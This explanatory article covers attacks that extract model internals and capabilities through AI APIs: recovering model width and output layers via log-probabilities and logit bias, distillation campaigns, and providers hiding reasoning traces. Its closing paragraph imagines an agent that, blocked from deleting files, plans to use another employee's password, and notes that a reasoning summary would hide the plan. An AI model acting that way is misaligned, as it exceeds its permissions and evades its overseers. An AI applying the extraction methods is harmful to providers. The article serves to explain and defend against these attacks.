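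A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, and picks a token. Every language-model API returns the resulting text. Some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of those probabilities, for the few most likely tokens. Some let the customer set a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. Developers use the bias to restrict a model to permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no".

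### Five tokens and a width of two

Before scoring the tokens, the model condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. The output layer has a row of weights for each token, and multiplying that row by the hidden state gives the token's logit.

The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. The largest version of LLaMA, a model family from Meta, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Here is a toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five:

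| Token | Weights in output layer | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| sun | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| snow | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| fog | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| wind | (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Prompt A produces the hidden state (2, 1), so the logit for "wind" is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Prompts B and C produce (1, 3) and (−1, 2).

Suppose an attacker sees only the three columns of logits. Each column has five numbers, but column C is column B minus column A. Any further prompt would also give a multiple of A plus a multiple of B, because the two numbers in the hidden state determine all five logits. Once the attacker sees that every new column is a combination of A and B, they know that the hidden state has a width of two.

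In general, if the columns of $Q$ are the replies, the columns of $H$ are the hidden states and $W$ is the output layer, then

$$Q = W H$$

and the number of independent columns in $Q$ can't exceed the width. Real models calculate with limited precision, so the replies never fit this pattern perfectly. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the replies vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. On six open models they got the width right to within one in five cases. They estimated 757 for the sixth, a small version of GPT-2 with a nominal width of 768, and found that it effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

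The same replies expose the output layer. In the toy model, columns A and B together equal the true weights multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. The attacker can't determine that matrix from the logits, because changing the output layer and applying the inverse change to every hidden state leaves the logits unchanged. This resembles the scaling ambiguity in ReLU networks.

### From a few log-probabilities to every logit

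The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned full logits. A log-probability is the logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token:

$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The differences between tokens' log-probabilities are therefore the same as those between their logits. For prompt A, "wind" has a log-probability of −0.20 and "snow" has −2.20, so both their log-probabilities and their logits differ by 2.

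If the API returns only the top two tokens, the attacker sees "wind" and "snow" but not "fog". Adding a bias of 10 to "fog" brings it into the top two, with a log-probability of −0.003, while "wind" has −6.003. "Fog" is now 6 above "wind", so without the bias it was 4 below. OpenAI's API returned five log-probabilities, so each query could reveal four new tokens, with the fifth as the reference.

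To find a width of 2,048, the attacker must cover slightly more than 2,048 tokens on each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts. That takes about a million queries if each query covers four tokens. Carlini and colleagues reported using fewer than four million queries on the OpenAI model of that width. OpenAI had permitted the tests and confirmed every width the researchers found.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the output layer |
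|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the output layer only from ada and babbage, and did not extract it from the other models, to keep those models' weights secure. After allowing for the unknown matrix, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007. On the open models, using randomly initialised weights as guesses gave an error of about 0.02.

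OpenAI asked them not to publish the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness, and in the same month they published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their queries cost under \$1,000.

Finlayson and colleagues also described uses, unrelated to theft, for knowing which combinations of logits a model can produce. Anyone who knows this can calculate a full set of scores from a few of them. In the toy model, for example, the logit for "snow" is always the sum of those for "rain" and "sun". The set of possible combinations also serves as a fingerprint that lets customers identify the model behind an API or detect certain kinds of update. A provider that withholds the scores also prevents its customers from making this check.

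### Which restriction stops the attack

In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped letting customers request log-probabilities for every token of their own prompt, which would have made the attack cheaper. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive, with measures like those the paper proposes.

Withholding the log-probabilities is not enough if users can still set a logit bias. The attacker can raise the bias on "fog" until the model outputs "fog" instead of "wind". The switch comes at a bias of 4, which is the difference between their logits. The attacker finds this point in the same way as a rounding edge. Text can't be adjusted by the tiny amounts this search requires, but the API's logit bias can.

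In tests, the best attack without log-probabilities took 3.7 queries per logit and recovered about 18 bits of precision. With five log-probabilities, it took a quarter of a query per logit and recovered 23 bits. Hiding the log-probabilities therefore multiplied the number of queries by about 15, though Carlini and colleagues put the overall saving from having both features at a factor of ten.

Removing the bias stops these attacks but also takes away a feature with legitimate uses. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses, or letting customers use either the bias or token probabilities but not both in one query. They also showed that a provider could mislead the attacker by adding random dimensions to the output layer, which made the small GPT-2 model appear to have a width of 1,024.

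Rounding to two decimals would change the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities by at most 0.01. This error would blur the drop in the singular values, but whether it hid the model's width would depend on how much the model's replies vary in the direction where they vary least.

Rounding would be a much stronger defence against an attack on a more restricted API, one that returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of −1 or none. In the toy model, lowering "snow" by 1 raises the probability of "wind" from 81.8% to 88.0%, so the attacker can calculate that "snow" had 11.1%. But for a token with a probability of one in a million, the reported log-probability would change by only 0.0000006. Rounding to four decimal places would hide that change, and in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at least nine-tenths must have probabilities of 0.0001 or less.

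Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. They left open whether such attacks threaten providers more than distillation does. By 2026, providers' public complaints were about distillation.

### Why the text is enough

A student model can learn from the text alone, since every token in an answer is a label from the target model's whole vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, each label carries up to 16.6 bits, about as many as a two-class score given to five decimal places. Most tokens are predictable and carry far less, but a 500-token answer still gives the student 500 training examples.

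If the API picks tokens at random, an attacker can estimate the hidden probabilities by sending the same prompt many times. In 1,000 replies to prompt A, the toy model would write "snow" about 111 times, which is enough to estimate the word's probability to within about one percentage point. Few distillers would do this, because they usually want the target's skills rather than its exact probabilities.

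An image classifier's provider can return a label and withhold the scores, but a language model's provider can't withhold the text, because customers are paying for it. Text alone can be enough to copy a model. Krishna and colleagues did this on a small scale in 2019 with a question-answering model that returned no scores. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that a developer can choose which skills to copy by choosing what to ask and how often.

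The training sets need not be large. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* describes a 2024 study in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They added translations to make 10,750 examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer pointed out that a team pays for each answer once and can train on it many times.

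That study was one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed. According to the review, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does. The practice is legal, and the dispute is over developers who break a provider's terms or use false accounts.

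### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
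| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

These figures and attributions come from Anthropic. It said it had traced each campaign to a developer with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, evidence about the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, support from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

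The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would therefore have done little to prevent the distillation, as expected from Kesarwani and colleagues' simulation of pooled queries against decision trees. Anthropic found that one reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary requests. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill.

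Google also reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In September, three US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had accused. The agencies estimated that the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

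### Hiding the reasoning

Providers have to return an answer, but they can withhold the reasoning that led to it. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. For 17 × 23, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 3 is 51, and that the sum is 391. A student model that sees these steps can learn a method rather than only the fact that the answer is 391.

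Hiding a model's reasoning trace or replacing it with a summary is a newer way for an API to return less information. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), its users normally see final responses, reasoning summaries and interactions with tools. OpenAI withholds the exact trace, which it calls protected reasoning.

The company tested how much the exact trace helps a distiller. Its researchers trained copies of the same pretrained student on a teacher model's coding and defensive cybersecurity work. Some copies trained on the exact traces, and others on what a user would see.

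Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that after the first stage of training, in which students imitated the teacher's examples, those trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than those trained on summaries. The researchers then trained the students further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. After that, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the students trained on exact traces stayed ahead only when they could use the most computation tested, and those trained on summaries did better with less.

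OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. This is reasonable if attackers have a lot of computation, but the experiment only modestly supports summaries as a defence. Further training removed most of the advantage of the exact traces, and a serious competitor would do that training anyway. One possible explanation is that students copying full traces learn to reason at length, which helps only when they have enough computation to finish. The comparison measures only what the traces add, not how much a student gains from the visible answers, summaries and tool interactions.

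People outside the companies have recovered protected reasoning through APIs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) reports that a campaign aiming to do this was active by early July.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and tested them with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. The average success rate for extracting reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These are internal results, and the model changed along with the safeguards. If 0.2% were the success rate of each attempt, a million attempts would yield 2,000 traces, so the protection also depends on limiting how many attempts attackers can make.

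### How much of the fall is due to restricted outputs

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by around 90 to 99%. The figure doesn't cover the ordinary answers they collected.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of measure. Anthropic restricted the output by limiting how reasoning data can move between accounts. It trained a two-stage classifier to block requests meant to extract the reasoning. It also acted against persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

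The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* links the fall to the limits on access to Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic credits its methods together. The total can't be divided between them, so it would be wrong to cite the 90 to 99% as the effect of restricting outputs. For example, the data collected by distillers could have fallen by 90% because bans halved their traffic and the other measures cut the data gained from each remaining request to a fifth, or because bans removed four-fifths of the traffic and the other measures halved the data gained per request.

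Anthropic also made the measurement itself, and it covers only Anthropic's platform. A distiller who gives up on Claude's reasoning can turn to another provider or settle for ordinary answers. The Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. Banning fraudulent accounts doesn't stop that trade, though hiding the reasoning keeps the exact traces out of the logs.

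Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the protections will withstand new techniques. *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), from the policy institute RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost or make the resulting models much worse.

### What customers lose

Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, the classifier could block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September the company has charged for some blocked requests, even when the model produced no answer. Several developers also had to change their software to work with the new limits. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

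Hiding the reasoning also makes the model harder to check. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an autonomous system is doing. He concedes that a chain of thought isn't always reliable, but argues that it often shows the first sign that something is going wrong.

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent finds it lacks permission to delete some files. The full trace might include a plan to use another employee's password. A summary might describe this as "resolving an access problem", and the customer would have no reason to intervene before the files were gone. The agent's tool-use log might reveal the password, but only after the agent had used it. A provider can monitor the full trace on the customer's behalf, but the customer has to trust the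 provider's check because they can't repeat it.
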